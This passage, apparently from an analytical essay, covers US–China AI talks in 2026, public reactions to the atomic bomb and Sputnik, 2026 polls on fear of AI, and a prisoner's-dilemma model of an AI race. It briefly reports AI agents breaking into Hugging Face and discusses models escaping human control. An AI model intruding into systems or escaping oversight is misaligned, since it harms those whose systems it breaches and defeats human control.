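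Trump's statements that week were mixed. He told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation for safety, as long as it did not "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Back in Washington, he announced "joint guardrails". Frudd reports that he said at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins".

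EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the November chip rule took effect on the day the two leaders met. The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so he is both restricting China's computing power and negotiating with China about its use. He sees no conflict between the two. Soviet and American leaders also negotiated over missiles while building them, but because Bessent does both, Beijing may find his assurances harder to believe.

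The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round, and officials prepared the second through the same trade channel, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Both countries want lower tariffs, which gives negotiators in this channel, who already know each other, a reason to keep meeting. But relying on the trade channel also means that a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt the talks on AI safety. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, suggested that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

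### Racing, bargaining and disbelief

| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Chip controls, deregulation, military AI | Goal of AI leadership by 2030, domestic chips, military AI |
| Bargaining | AI dialogue, incident channel, Shenzhen understanding | The same, with wider calls for cooperation |
| Disbelief | H200 sales, Trump's dismissal of the warnings | Possibly the few H200 orders and the support for open-source AI |

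Disbelief is the hardest to identify because it can mean doubting that AI will give anyone a decisive advantage or doubting that AI could escape human control. Trump clearly rejects the more extreme warnings about control, although he told the summit that AI had "some bad elements". His slogan about winning "SI" suggests that he believes in a decisive advantage, but his administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the slogan could mean only having the most successful AI companies. Selling H200s to China fits this narrower meaning better.

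Xi takes the danger of losing control more seriously, at least in public. If Delaney is right that many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, Xi may be thinking of more ordinary failures, which would help explain why his government refuses to slow down.

Bessent barely mentions the danger of losing control of AI when he explains American policy. He called the American AI laboratories "our shield against SI" and said they must keep their lead, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). He also told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face over the summer belonged to OpenAI. A larger American lead might protect the United States from Chinese hackers, but it would not protect anyone from an American model that escaped.

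American leaders have said publicly that the winner of the AI race takes everything and that they intend to win, which could give China a motive for preventive attack. China's actions so far suggest that it does not fully believe them, or does not think the race is close to being decided.

Alex Capri, a trade and technology specialist quoted by CBS News, thinks Washington and Beijing face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be safer with restraint but each speeds up for fear of the other. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each state would keep racing even if it were certain the other had stopped, so trust alone would not help. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is more hopeful, because verification could be enough for both countries to slow down together.

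Matt Sheehan, also of the Carnegie Endowment, proposes that each country reduce the risks of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other does, an approach that would work in either case. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, doubts that a grand agreement or a coordinated slowdown is the right way to approach China. She would start with smaller steps, such as sharing advice on cybersecurity and preventing terrorists from misusing AI. The September dialogue is closer to her suggestion than to Amodei's.

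### Spies, and plans that would stay secret

American officials are worried about spying. In October prosecutors accused a Saudi engineer at OpenAI of hiding a sophisticated recording device in an office that the company often used for confidential meetings. Clayton said the case showed how far people would go to overtake the United States or stay close to it. He also said that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have significant technical capability (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*).

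The accusation is unproven. Even if it is true, the theft would not show that the thief expected superintelligence, because companies also steal each other's product plans. If Katzke and Futerman are right, successful espionage may even make an attack less likely.

Public documents are a poor guide to whether either government is planning sabotage or an attack. Kennedy's plans against the Chinese bomb stayed secret for decades, and a cyberattack on a training run might look like an accident even to its victim. Diplomacy doesn't prove peaceful intentions either. Kennedy's envoy was in Moscow to negotiate a test ban when he sounded out Khrushchev about the Chinese programme.

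## Did publics panic over the atomic bomb and Sputnik?

Most Americans did not panic over the atomic bomb or Sputnik, as disaster researchers define the word. After Hiroshima, a majority saw a real danger that atomic bombs would one day fall on the United States, but few spent much time worrying about it. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, politicians and newspapers sounded more alarmed than the people pollsters interviewed.

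People use "panic" for at least four kinds of behaviour: fleeing without regard for others, feeling anxious for months or years, rushing to sell shares or withdraw savings, and demanding that the government do something. Any of these can occur without the others. For example, a voter may demand that the government build bomb shelters without feeling anxious about nuclear war.

A financial panic can happen even when most people are calm. A bank with enough cash to repay a tenth of its deposits is in trouble once customers try to withdraw more than that, and anyone who sees a queue forming has good reason to join it. American share prices fell in October 1957, but a recession had begun in August, so Sputnik was at most one cause of the fall.

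### What people do in disasters

The sociologist Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, starts from a dictionary definition of panic as excessive fear that leads to "extravagant or injudicious efforts to secure safety". Terror alone does not meet this definition, and neither does running away from a collapsing building, because that is sensible. According to Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, some scholars use the word for groundless fear, while others use it for flight in which people abandon even the strongest social norms, as when parents leave their young children behind.

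People rarely flee in panic. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center in the United States, told Clarke that its nearly 700 field studies contained only "a very few marginal instances" of anything like panic. After the Second World War, American researchers studied German and Japanese cities that had suffered firestorms and atomic attacks. They recorded terror and anguish but little chaos, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm.

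In 1977 a fire at a Kentucky nightclub killed 165 people. About 1,200 people were in the main room, and at first they queued calmly at the exits. Clarke thinks more would have survived if they had felt urgency sooner. The 2005 *Psychiatry* review *Understanding mass panic and other collective responses to threat and disaster* likewise found that people may delay fleeing so long that they endanger themselves. They usually look for familiar people and places first.

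The finding depends partly on a strict definition of panic. When fire entered the nightclub's main room, some people screamed, pushed and jumped over tables. Clarke does not count this as panic because they did not attack or trample others to save themselves, though many witnesses would call it panic. He also acknowledges that nobody has surveyed all disasters, so there is no statistical measure of how often panic occurs.

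Americans who read about Hiroshima or Sputnik in a newspaper did not face the combination of conditions that usually has to be present before people panic. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* lists four: people believe they are about to be trapped in a confined space, the ways out are closing rapidly, flight seems the only way to survive, and nobody is available to help. Quarantelli adds that people with no hope of escape, such as the crew of a sunken submarine, do not panic.

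### When people think the attack has begun

A false alarm is a closer test, because people must decide how to respond to an attack they believe is under way. The most famous case is the 1938 American radio play about a Martian invasion. Quarantelli points out that only 12% of the audience thought it might be real news, and that the stories of people fleeing came mostly from sensational newspaper reports.

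Researchers studied a later Swedish case more systematically. A radio station broadcast a fictional news programme about a nuclear accident, and within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic. The researchers surveyed the audience and found that fewer than 10% had believed the programme, fewer than 1% had done anything in response, and nobody had fled. But the case is better evidence of how journalists report panic than of how frightened people behave, since most listeners never thought they were in danger.

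On 13 January 2018 a state emergency worker in Hawaii mistakenly sent a mobile phone alert warning of an incoming ballistic missile. It told people to take shelter and said it was not a drill. The state sent a correction to phones 38 minutes later. News reports described families sheltering in bathrooms, people calling relatives to say goodbye, students running across a university campus, and a man lowering children into a storm drain.

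Many of these people were clearly terrified, but they mostly did what the alert had told them to do. Running for shelter is reasonable when a missile may be minutes away. But these accounts are anecdotes, and anecdotes misled the public about the Mars broadcast. Hawaii is also a weak test of the claim that people rarely flee, because nobody could have left the islands in time. People in a city with open roads might have fled chaotically.

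### Fear of panic among those in charge

People in authority often expect the public to panic, and they act on that expectation. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) write that leaders may fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves. They drew on their own research on the 2001 anthrax attacks and call their argument "evocative, not definitive".

During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, representatives of the plant's operator failed to tell even government officials how serious the accident was. They said they were trying to ease "panic and concern". Clarke thinks such secrecy does lasting harm, because people who learn that officials misled them may ignore a genuine warning later.

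Many experts feared that computers would misread the date and fail when the year 2000 began. Before then, the head of the president's commission on the problem came to see public overreaction as one of the biggest remaining dangers. Lyons's *The Gallup Brain* reports a December 1999 poll in which 42% of Americans had stockpiled supplies or meant to, while only 22% expected to feel apprehensive or fearful on New Year's Eve. At least a fifth of Americans therefore had stockpiled or meant to without expecting to be afraid, though an official who saw only empty shelves might have mistaken this for panic.

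### After Hiroshima

Gallup interviewed Americans on 24–29 August 1945, less than three weeks after the United States bombed Nagasaki, and found that 69% thought developing the atomic bomb was a good thing and 17% a bad thing. Japan had just agreed to surrender, so many were probably expressing relief that the war was over. Oregon State University's *Dear Professor Einstein* describes the mood as a mixture of pride, relief and fear, with images of atomic destruction spreading through public discussion.

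By autumn pollsters were asking about the future. Jackson (1946) collected their results in *The Quarter's Polls*, including only polls of a cross-section of the whole population. The months below are when pollsters released the figures.

| Question to Americans, 1945 | Answers |
|---|---|
| What is the country's most important problem over the next year? (October) | Jobs 42%, strikes 32%, controlling the atomic bomb 2% |
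| Can the United States keep the secret of the bomb? (October) | Yes 22%, other nations will develop bombs 65% |
| Who should control the secret? (October) | The United States 71%, the United Nations 17% |
| Has the bomb changed the chances of a future war? (November) | Decreased them 47%, increased them 16% |
| Do you wish nobody had discovered the bomb? (December) | Yes 34%, glad of the discovery 52% |
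| How much danger is there of an atomic attack on the United States within 25 years? (December) | Very real 59%, slight 24%, none 10% |

Only 2% of respondents named control of the bomb as the most urgent problem, but 59% saw a very real danger of an atomic attack. These answers are compatible because the first question was about the next year and the second was about the next 25. A former munitions worker could reasonably expect an atomic war within 25 years and still worry more about finding a job that year.

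Eberhart (1947) reports the same pattern in a national study from 1946. Interviewers questioned people in June and August, before and after the United States tested atomic bombs on ships at Bikini atoll. Of those interviewed, 98% had heard of the bomb, and almost everyone stressed how destructive it was. Yet half said they were not at all worried, many others were worried very little, and only a quarter admitted to being worried.

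She found that only one in seven of those who weren't worried said the bomb posed no threat to America, for example because no other country could make one. A smaller group felt personally safe because they were old or lived far from any likely target. Most of the rest accepted that the bomb was dangerous but thought worrying was useless, were too busy to worry, or considered it a matter for the government and scientists.

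Some of the calm came from confidence in American science. Well over a third of those interviewed thought the United States would develop a defence against the bomb before any other country could build one, and only a quarter said there was no defence. According to Lyons, Gallup had found even more optimism two months after the war ended, when 53% thought Americans could develop a way to protect themselves.

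Information did not necessarily change people's attitudes. Many told Eberhart's interviewers that other countries would soon have the bomb, but then said the bomb would keep the peace because nobody else would dare to provoke America. They knew the American monopoly would end but reasoned as if it would last. Better public information might therefore have done little to make people more worried, and officials who withheld facts for fear of alarming the public may have been wrong to expect alarm.

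Americans were calm about the bomb, but they overwhelmingly opposed giving the United Nations control of it. Many thought this meant giving the secret to foreign countries. They believed the world was safe while America alone had the bomb, because America had no wish to attack anyone. Eberhart noticed that very few considered how this might look to other countries. Stalin saw it differently and had made a Soviet bomb a priority within two weeks of Hiroshima. A calm public can therefore support the policies that produce a security dilemma as readily as a frightened one.

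### Sputnik

Sputnik alarmed experts because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit might also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The alarm built over several days as politicians and commentators worked out what the launch meant for national security, according to an account published by NASA. On 9 October President Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite posed "no additional threat to the United States". *Life* magazine ran an article titled "The Case for Being Panicky".

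Pollsters found much less alarm. A history on NASA's website concludes from several polls that public concern was not great. In a Gallup sample from Washington and Chicago, only half thought Sputnik had damaged American prestige, and 60% expected the United States to make the next great advance. Opinion Research Corporation found that 13% believed the country had fallen dangerously behind. If its sample represented the nation, that was still more than ten million adults, who could have written many alarmed letters to newspapers.

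Some of this calm was misplaced. The *Minneapolis Star and Tribune* found that 65% of the Minnesotans it polled thought the United States could launch a satellite within 30 days of the Soviet success. The first American attempt exploded on 6 December after rising a few feet, and the country did not get a satellite into orbit until 31 January 1958, almost four months after Sputnik.

Other accounts describe a much stronger public reaction. NASA's *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age* compares the effect on public opinion to that of Pearl Harbor and says that Eisenhower's administration misjudged it. In American Heritage's view, the press persuaded its readers, since Gallup soon found that half of Americans believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. But people can believe a rival is ahead without being afraid, and this belief was reasonable in 1957 because the Soviets had already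 tested an intercontinental missile. Some Americans were thrilled. One, quoted in PBS's *Sputnik's Impact on America*, saw the satellite from a college football field and remembered being "electrified, delirious".

The polls are the better evidence of what ordinary people thought in the first weeks, though Gallup's covered only two cities and the Minneapolis poll covered only one state. They count against the idea that a terrified public forced its leaders to act, but they don't rule out that Sputnik caused some fear.

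Leaders still acted after Sputnik. Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* argues that American newspapers helped create the space race, because their outcry forced Eisenhower to expand his satellite plans and convinced the Soviets to press ahead with a second Sputnik. In 1958 Congress created NASA, which opened that October and gave scientists the civilian space programme that many of them had wanted. Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and for better teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages.

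Student loans and a civilian space agency were reasonable ways to seek safety, even if exaggerated fears explain their timing. The same alarm also made the supposed missile gap easier to believe, and there is a stronger case for calling that an overreaction. "Elite panic" fairly describes some politicians and editors in late 1957, but not Eisenhower, who was accused of complacency. He may have made the alarm worse by playing down an event that many people thought was important.

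### Fear that polls may miss

People may hide their fears from an interviewer, or not think of them until asked. Eberhart's interviewers partly allowed for this by first asking how worried other people were, which can make it easier to admit one's own worry. Long interviews also let people explain their answers. But someone who says there is no use in worrying may be coping with fear, and no survey from 1946 can fully distinguish that from not being afraid.

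Poll results on nuclear fear depend heavily on how the question is worded. According to The Harvard Crimson, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer led a 1954 poll of 6,500 Americans and found that only 8% worried most about war and other world problems. Around 1961, Gallup asked whether fears of nuclear war or fallout had affected people's outlook or plans. About 30% described a general dread, 11% said it was hard to plan for the future, and 10% were pessimistic or unsure whether they would wake up alive each day.

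Stouffer's respondents had to choose their greatest worry, so they could fear war and still name money or health. Gallup's question mentioned fear and invited people to describe its effects, which probably led more people to report it. But the danger had also grown by 1961, when the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles. *One Nation Underground*, a history of fallout shelters, finds that anxiety rose in polls through the 1950s. Lasting anxiety seems to have come more from a rival acquiring the bomb over the following years than from the first news of it.

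Disaster research is of limited use for understanding how people respond to such a slow threat. Fires and earthquakes last for minutes or hours, and the people caught in them can see what is happening and help one another. An arms race has no equivalent of an orderly evacuation. Eberhart thought that public attitudes in 1946 could change quickly if danger became imminent, so the early calm might not last.

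The slow threat affected what people wanted their government to do. In 1960, 72% of Americans favoured a law requiring every community to build public bomb shelters. In a 1951 Gallup poll, 67% said the United States should drop an atomic bomb first in an all-out war with Russia, while 20% would use one only if the enemy had used one first. Gallup suggests that concern about safety may have contributed to this result, although American troops were also fighting in Korea. The question assumed that an all-out war had begun, so it did not measure support for a preventive war, but a president in a crisis would have had public support for using nuclear weapons first.

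## How are publics reacting to the prospect of superintelligence?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast and could one day endanger humanity, but few have joined a campaign against superintelligence. Far more oppose data centres near their homes, mainly because of the water and electricity the centres use. Pollsters usually ask about AI in general rather than superintelligence by name, so someone who fears extinction and someone who fears losing a call-centre job may give the same answer.

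### What are people afraid of?

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in late June 2026 and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The concerned share rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, to 52% in the summer of 2023. It has hardly changed since then, although AI has improved greatly.

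An Ipsos poll for Reuters that ended on 5 October 2026 came closer to the subject of superintelligence. Of 3,526 registered voters, 62% said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Because of the word "could", a voter who puts the chance at 1% can agree, as can one who puts it at 90%. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

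Even more Americans fear for jobs. In the October poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 60% said the same of illegal immigration. Pew found that 71% of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In June, 53% of Americans feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work (Reuters, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 2026). Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down his local highway all day and night (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

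Many Americans fear both that AI will eliminate jobs and that people will lose control of it. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 71% worried about AI putting too many people out of work permanently, and 67% said it would have consequences that people could not ultimately control, so at least 38% held both views. A politician who promised to protect jobs from AI would be addressing many of the same people as one who promised to keep it under control.

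Opposition to data centres has more practical causes. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a survey from 2 to 18 March 2026, which asked Americans for the first time whether they would favour an AI data centre in their area. It found that 71% were opposed, 48% strongly, while only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. In April Gallup asked opponents to explain their view in their own words. Half mentioned data centres' use of resources, chiefly water and energy, and others mentioned pollution, traffic or higher bills. Only a minority cited concerns about AI itself.

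These opponents of data centres may care more about AI than their explanations suggest. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. People who dislike AI may be quicker to object to its buildings, but living near a noisy building site could also turn people against AI.

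### How much does AI matter to voters?

CBS News found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, but not the most important one. In every Senate battleground, a majority of voters opposed having a data centre nearby. Most opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans were also opposed, but this did not stop most of them from voting for Republican candidates.

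Researchers at Chapman University compare fears directly in their annual Survey of American Fears. They asked 1,221 adults in April 2026 how afraid they were of a long list of dangers, and Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* gives the share who were afraid or very afraid:

| Fear | Afraid or very afraid |
|---|---|
| Corrupt government officials | 61.1% |
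| The United States entering another world war | 58% |
| AI harming the political process | 51.9% |
| A loved one becoming seriously ill | 51.8% |
| A loved one dying | 50.6% |
| AI harming the economy | 49.7% |

About as many Americans fear what AI will do to politics as fear illness in their family. Two AI fears entered the top ten for the first time in 2026, but this does not show that they had grown, because the researchers had not asked about them before. Both also concern damage that present-day AI could do without superintelligence.

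### Did the warnings of September 2026 change opinion?

In early September a researcher at Anthropic resigned publicly over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this at more than 10% within a decade, and days later the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. In an Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults over the four days to 20 September, 69% said they had followed news of these calls. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. More respondents thought a slowdown would be good (55%) than bad (13%).

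Those large majorities may have existed before September. Seeing whether opinion moved requires comparing answers to similar questions over time. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a February figure for views on the speed of AI, and YouGov (2026) gives one for May. Ortutay and Sanders report a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, published on 8 October.

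| Opinion | Before the warnings | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | Pew Research Center, February: 63%; YouGov, May: 71% | Ortutay and Sanders, October: 64% |
| AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | August 2025: roughly 62% | October: 62% |
| AI is having a negative impact on society | August 2026: 36% | September: 39% |
| The government should not use AI to choose military targets | August 2025: 49% | October: 57% |

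The first two rows show no lasting change. The third row's 39% was the highest figure since Ipsos began asking in March, but if the August sample was about as large as September's, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about four points. The fourth row shows a real increase, but over fourteen months that included a war with Iran, so the warnings may have had little to do with it.

Most Americans already thought AI could threaten civilisation before company leaders and researchers warned in September 2026 that it might destroy humanity. In May 2023, 61% held this view, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). The warnings may have made people surer or more worried, but a yes-or-no question cannot measure this.

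Distrust may also have weakened their message. When the pollster Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults in June, 43% thought the regulations proposed by the AI industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). Someone in the first group could easily see a chief executive's call for caution as another attempt to hold back competitors.

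Opinion of AI had been worsening for reasons more ordinary than superintelligence. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Young adults are among the most negative. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively* reports that nearly half of those aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten adults overall.

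All these polls predate METR's report on Anthropic and the reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Some politicians have responded to that news. After Alexandr Wang warned that superintelligence was arriving, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

### Does the race with China make people want more speed?

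Most American voters favor caution on AI even when a pollster mentions competition with China, although politicians often argue that slowing down would hand China victory. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully, to manage the risks to the United States, and advancing rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 chose careful development and 2 in 10 chose rapid advancement. In the September Ipsos poll, which offered a similar choice without naming China, 73% said safe and responsible development was more important, and 23% said staying ahead of the rest of the world was.

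Neither poll tested the effect of mentioning China by mentioning it to a random half of respondents. Perhaps 90% would have chosen care in the Fox News poll if the question had not mentioned China. The mention may instead have made people think of war and want more care. Comparing the two polls does not show which is true, because they differed in wording, date and sample.

Both questions also made people choose between things that many of them want. When the Associated Press and NORC let Americans rate each goal separately, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China. In 2025 research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness, Gallup found that Americans favour both American progress in AI and rules to make it safe.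 People who want both might support a slowdown if China joined it but oppose one otherwise.

The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) cites a July 2024 poll in which three out of four voters were sceptical of the argument for racing. The poll came from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, and Public Citizen campaigns for regulation, so the poll's wording needs more scrutiny than Gallup's. But its result is close to that of a Fox News poll, and Fox's audience leans Republican and might be expected to favour the president's position. Trump often uses the race argument, and 67% of Americans disapprove of how he has handled AI.

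### Are other countries as worried?

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*).

The contrast with China is especially large. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. But Ipsos interviews people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the population. Some respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. The question was also about products people can buy, and a person who likes a translation app may still fear superintelligence. The survey is therefore weak evidence that the Chinese public would support a race to build superintelligence.

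Trust in government may explain part of the difference between countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 81% of people in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia trust their own government to regulate AI, against a global average of 54%. Ipsos (2026) describes the United States as an outlier that combines low trust with high nervousness. If Americans are nervous partly because they doubt that anyone is in charge, a credible regulator might calm them even if AI became no safer.

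Australians resemble Americans more closely. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports that almost two-thirds of Australians think AI is moving too fast, and that their main concerns are jobs, privacy and criminal misuse. It does not list losing control of AI among them. The campaign wants stronger rules, so it had little reason to leave out that fear if many people had named it.

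### What have people done?

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and until there was "strong public buy-in".

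Many more people support such a measure than have signed the statement calling for it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it is safe. That would be more than 150 million people. Even if every signatory were American, fewer than one supporter in a thousand would have signed. Many supporters had presumably never heard of the statement. It is also easy to tell a pollster that a technology should be safe first, and respondents did not have to weigh a pause against the medicines or jobs it might delay.

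Protests have been small too. On 21 March 2026 demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and marched to xAI's office to call for a pause. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) includes a photograph of what its caption calls a small group with signs outside New York's City Hall, before a council hearing on AI safety in October. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from someone once associated with a protest group, though one person's threat is little evidence of public opinion.

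Campaigns against data centres have achieved much more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that opposition to local data centres rose from 49% in a survey ending in March 2026 to 61% in another in June and July. Other opinions about AI hardly changed. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it stayed at 68%. In November voters approved many restrictions on data centres and elected several candidates who had made opposition to the centres central to their campaigns.

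Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could disrupt about 30% of the computing capacity that American companies plan to add in 2028. People worried about their water supply may therefore do more to slow superintelligence development than people worried about extinction. But these pauses would slow it only in the United States, and companies could still build elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

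### Why did AI shares fall?

Investors have twice rushed to sell AI shares, both times because they were worried about profits. On 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its value, almost $600 billion, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model that it said had been cheap to train. Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer of Nvidia's chips.

The second sell-off came on 5 November 2026, two days after the midterms. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.4%, its worst day since April 2025. Nvidia fell 9.3% and its rival AMD 17.3%, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Wall Street Has AI-Induced Bloodbath As Exchange Has Worst Day Of Year* (2026). Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) links the fall to voters' support for limits on data centres. CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech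 companies amid AI risks* reports fears that the Democrats' victories would slow construction.

The election can't be the whole explanation, because investors already knew the main results the day before, when the S&P 500 rose 1.6%. Two other chip companies, Qualcomm and Arm, had also just disappointed investors. But if the explanation is broadly right, investors sold because they thought the AI boom might slow down, which should have relieved anyone who feared superintelligence.

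Share prices are a poor measure of that fear. Selling Nvidia would not protect an investor who expects AI to kill everyone, and an investor who expects AI to make its owners immensely rich has a reason to buy. Even after the fall, the S&P 500 was about 7.4% higher than at the start of the year.

### Is any of this panic?

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. People can believe this without being terrified, as many Americans believed it of the atomic bomb in 1946.

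Many Americans use AI despite distrusting or fearing it. In March 2026, 51% told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they used it for research, although only 21% trusted the information it gave them most or almost all of the time. The Chapman researchers found more fear among people who avoid AI. Of those who never use it, 55% were afraid that it would harm politics, compared with 46% of those who use it at least weekly. Fear may keep some people from using AI, or using it may make some people less afraid.

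The November sell-off was closer to a financial panic, but it reportedly lasted only a day. Investors also had a sensible reason to value chipmakers less, because fewer data centres might be built.

The last possible overreaction is the demand for government action. In October, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation of AI. This would be an overreaction only if the danger were small or the rules did more harm than good. If Hubinger is right that the chance of extinction within a decade exceeds 10%, a slowdown is a modest request. Someone who thinks the danger is far smaller could still reasonably want rules to prevent more break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

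The public may instead be too calm, like the crowd in the Kentucky nightclub fire. Americans cannot vote to replace their president or Congress until the next national election, in November 2028. If Lifland and colleagues are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, it will exist before then.

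## Would states race for an AI they could fully control?

States would probably race for an AI they could fully control if they expected the winner to gain much more than the loser. Theorists who model the race usually represent the danger of losing control as a number, and in most models states race when that number is set to zero. The models give less support to the idea that fear of losing control holds states back, because that fear restrains a state only if it trusts its rival to hold back too.

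### Two countries and one prize

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Neither knows the other's choice, and exactly one of them will build AGI first. The winner gets a payoff of A and the loser gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the dangers of hasty development.

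Suppose A is 10, B is 0 and x is 0.2. (B is slightly above zero in the paper, but only the gap between A and B affects the choice.) The table shows each country's expected payoff, with the first country's payoff first.

| | Second country at baseline | Second country accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| First country at baseline | 5, 5 | 2 − c, 8 − c |
| First country accelerates | 8 − c, 2 − c | 5 − c, 5 − c |

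If its rival stays at baseline, a country that accelerates gets 8 − c instead of 5, so accelerating pays when c is below 3. In general it pays when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the gain from winning. If the rival accelerates, both countries suffer c whether or not the other joins the race, so joining raises a country's payoff from 2 − c to 5 − c, however large c is.

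When c is between 0 and 3, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both accelerate and each gets 5 − c, although each would have got 5 if both had held back. When c is above 3, they are in a coordination game. If both hold back, neither gains by accelerating, but if both accelerate, neither gains by slowing down alone.

With perfect control and no other dangers, c is zero and each country accelerates whatever its rival does. Each then gets a payoff of 5, the same as if both had held back. The race does no harm in this model, so the countries have no reason to agree to stop it.

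Real races cost money, which the model leaves out. Suppose accelerating costs each country 1 unit of resources. Each would still do it, because it gains 3 before that cost, but both would end up with 4 instead of 5. They would then have a reason to agree to slow down, but each would also be tempted to cheat. If accelerating cost more than 3, neither country would race, even against a rival that did.

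Even full control would leave c above zero. Abraham and colleagues also count the misuse of AI to create weapons of mass destruction, and instability between great powers. Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war, whether or not the AI obeys its owner. If c is 4 and the danger of losing control accounts for 3 of it, solving the control problem would reduce c to 1. Two countries that could have kept an agreement to hold back would then each have a reason to break it.

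Control might also make the prize bigger, since an AI that is sure to obey is worth more to its owner. Abraham and colleagues treat the prize and the danger as independent, which they list as a limitation of their model. If a 15% chance of failure reduced the expected prize from 10 to 8.5, a country would gain 2.55 instead of 3 by accelerating. Perfect control would remove the danger and bring the gain back to 3.

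### Does fear of losing control hold states back?

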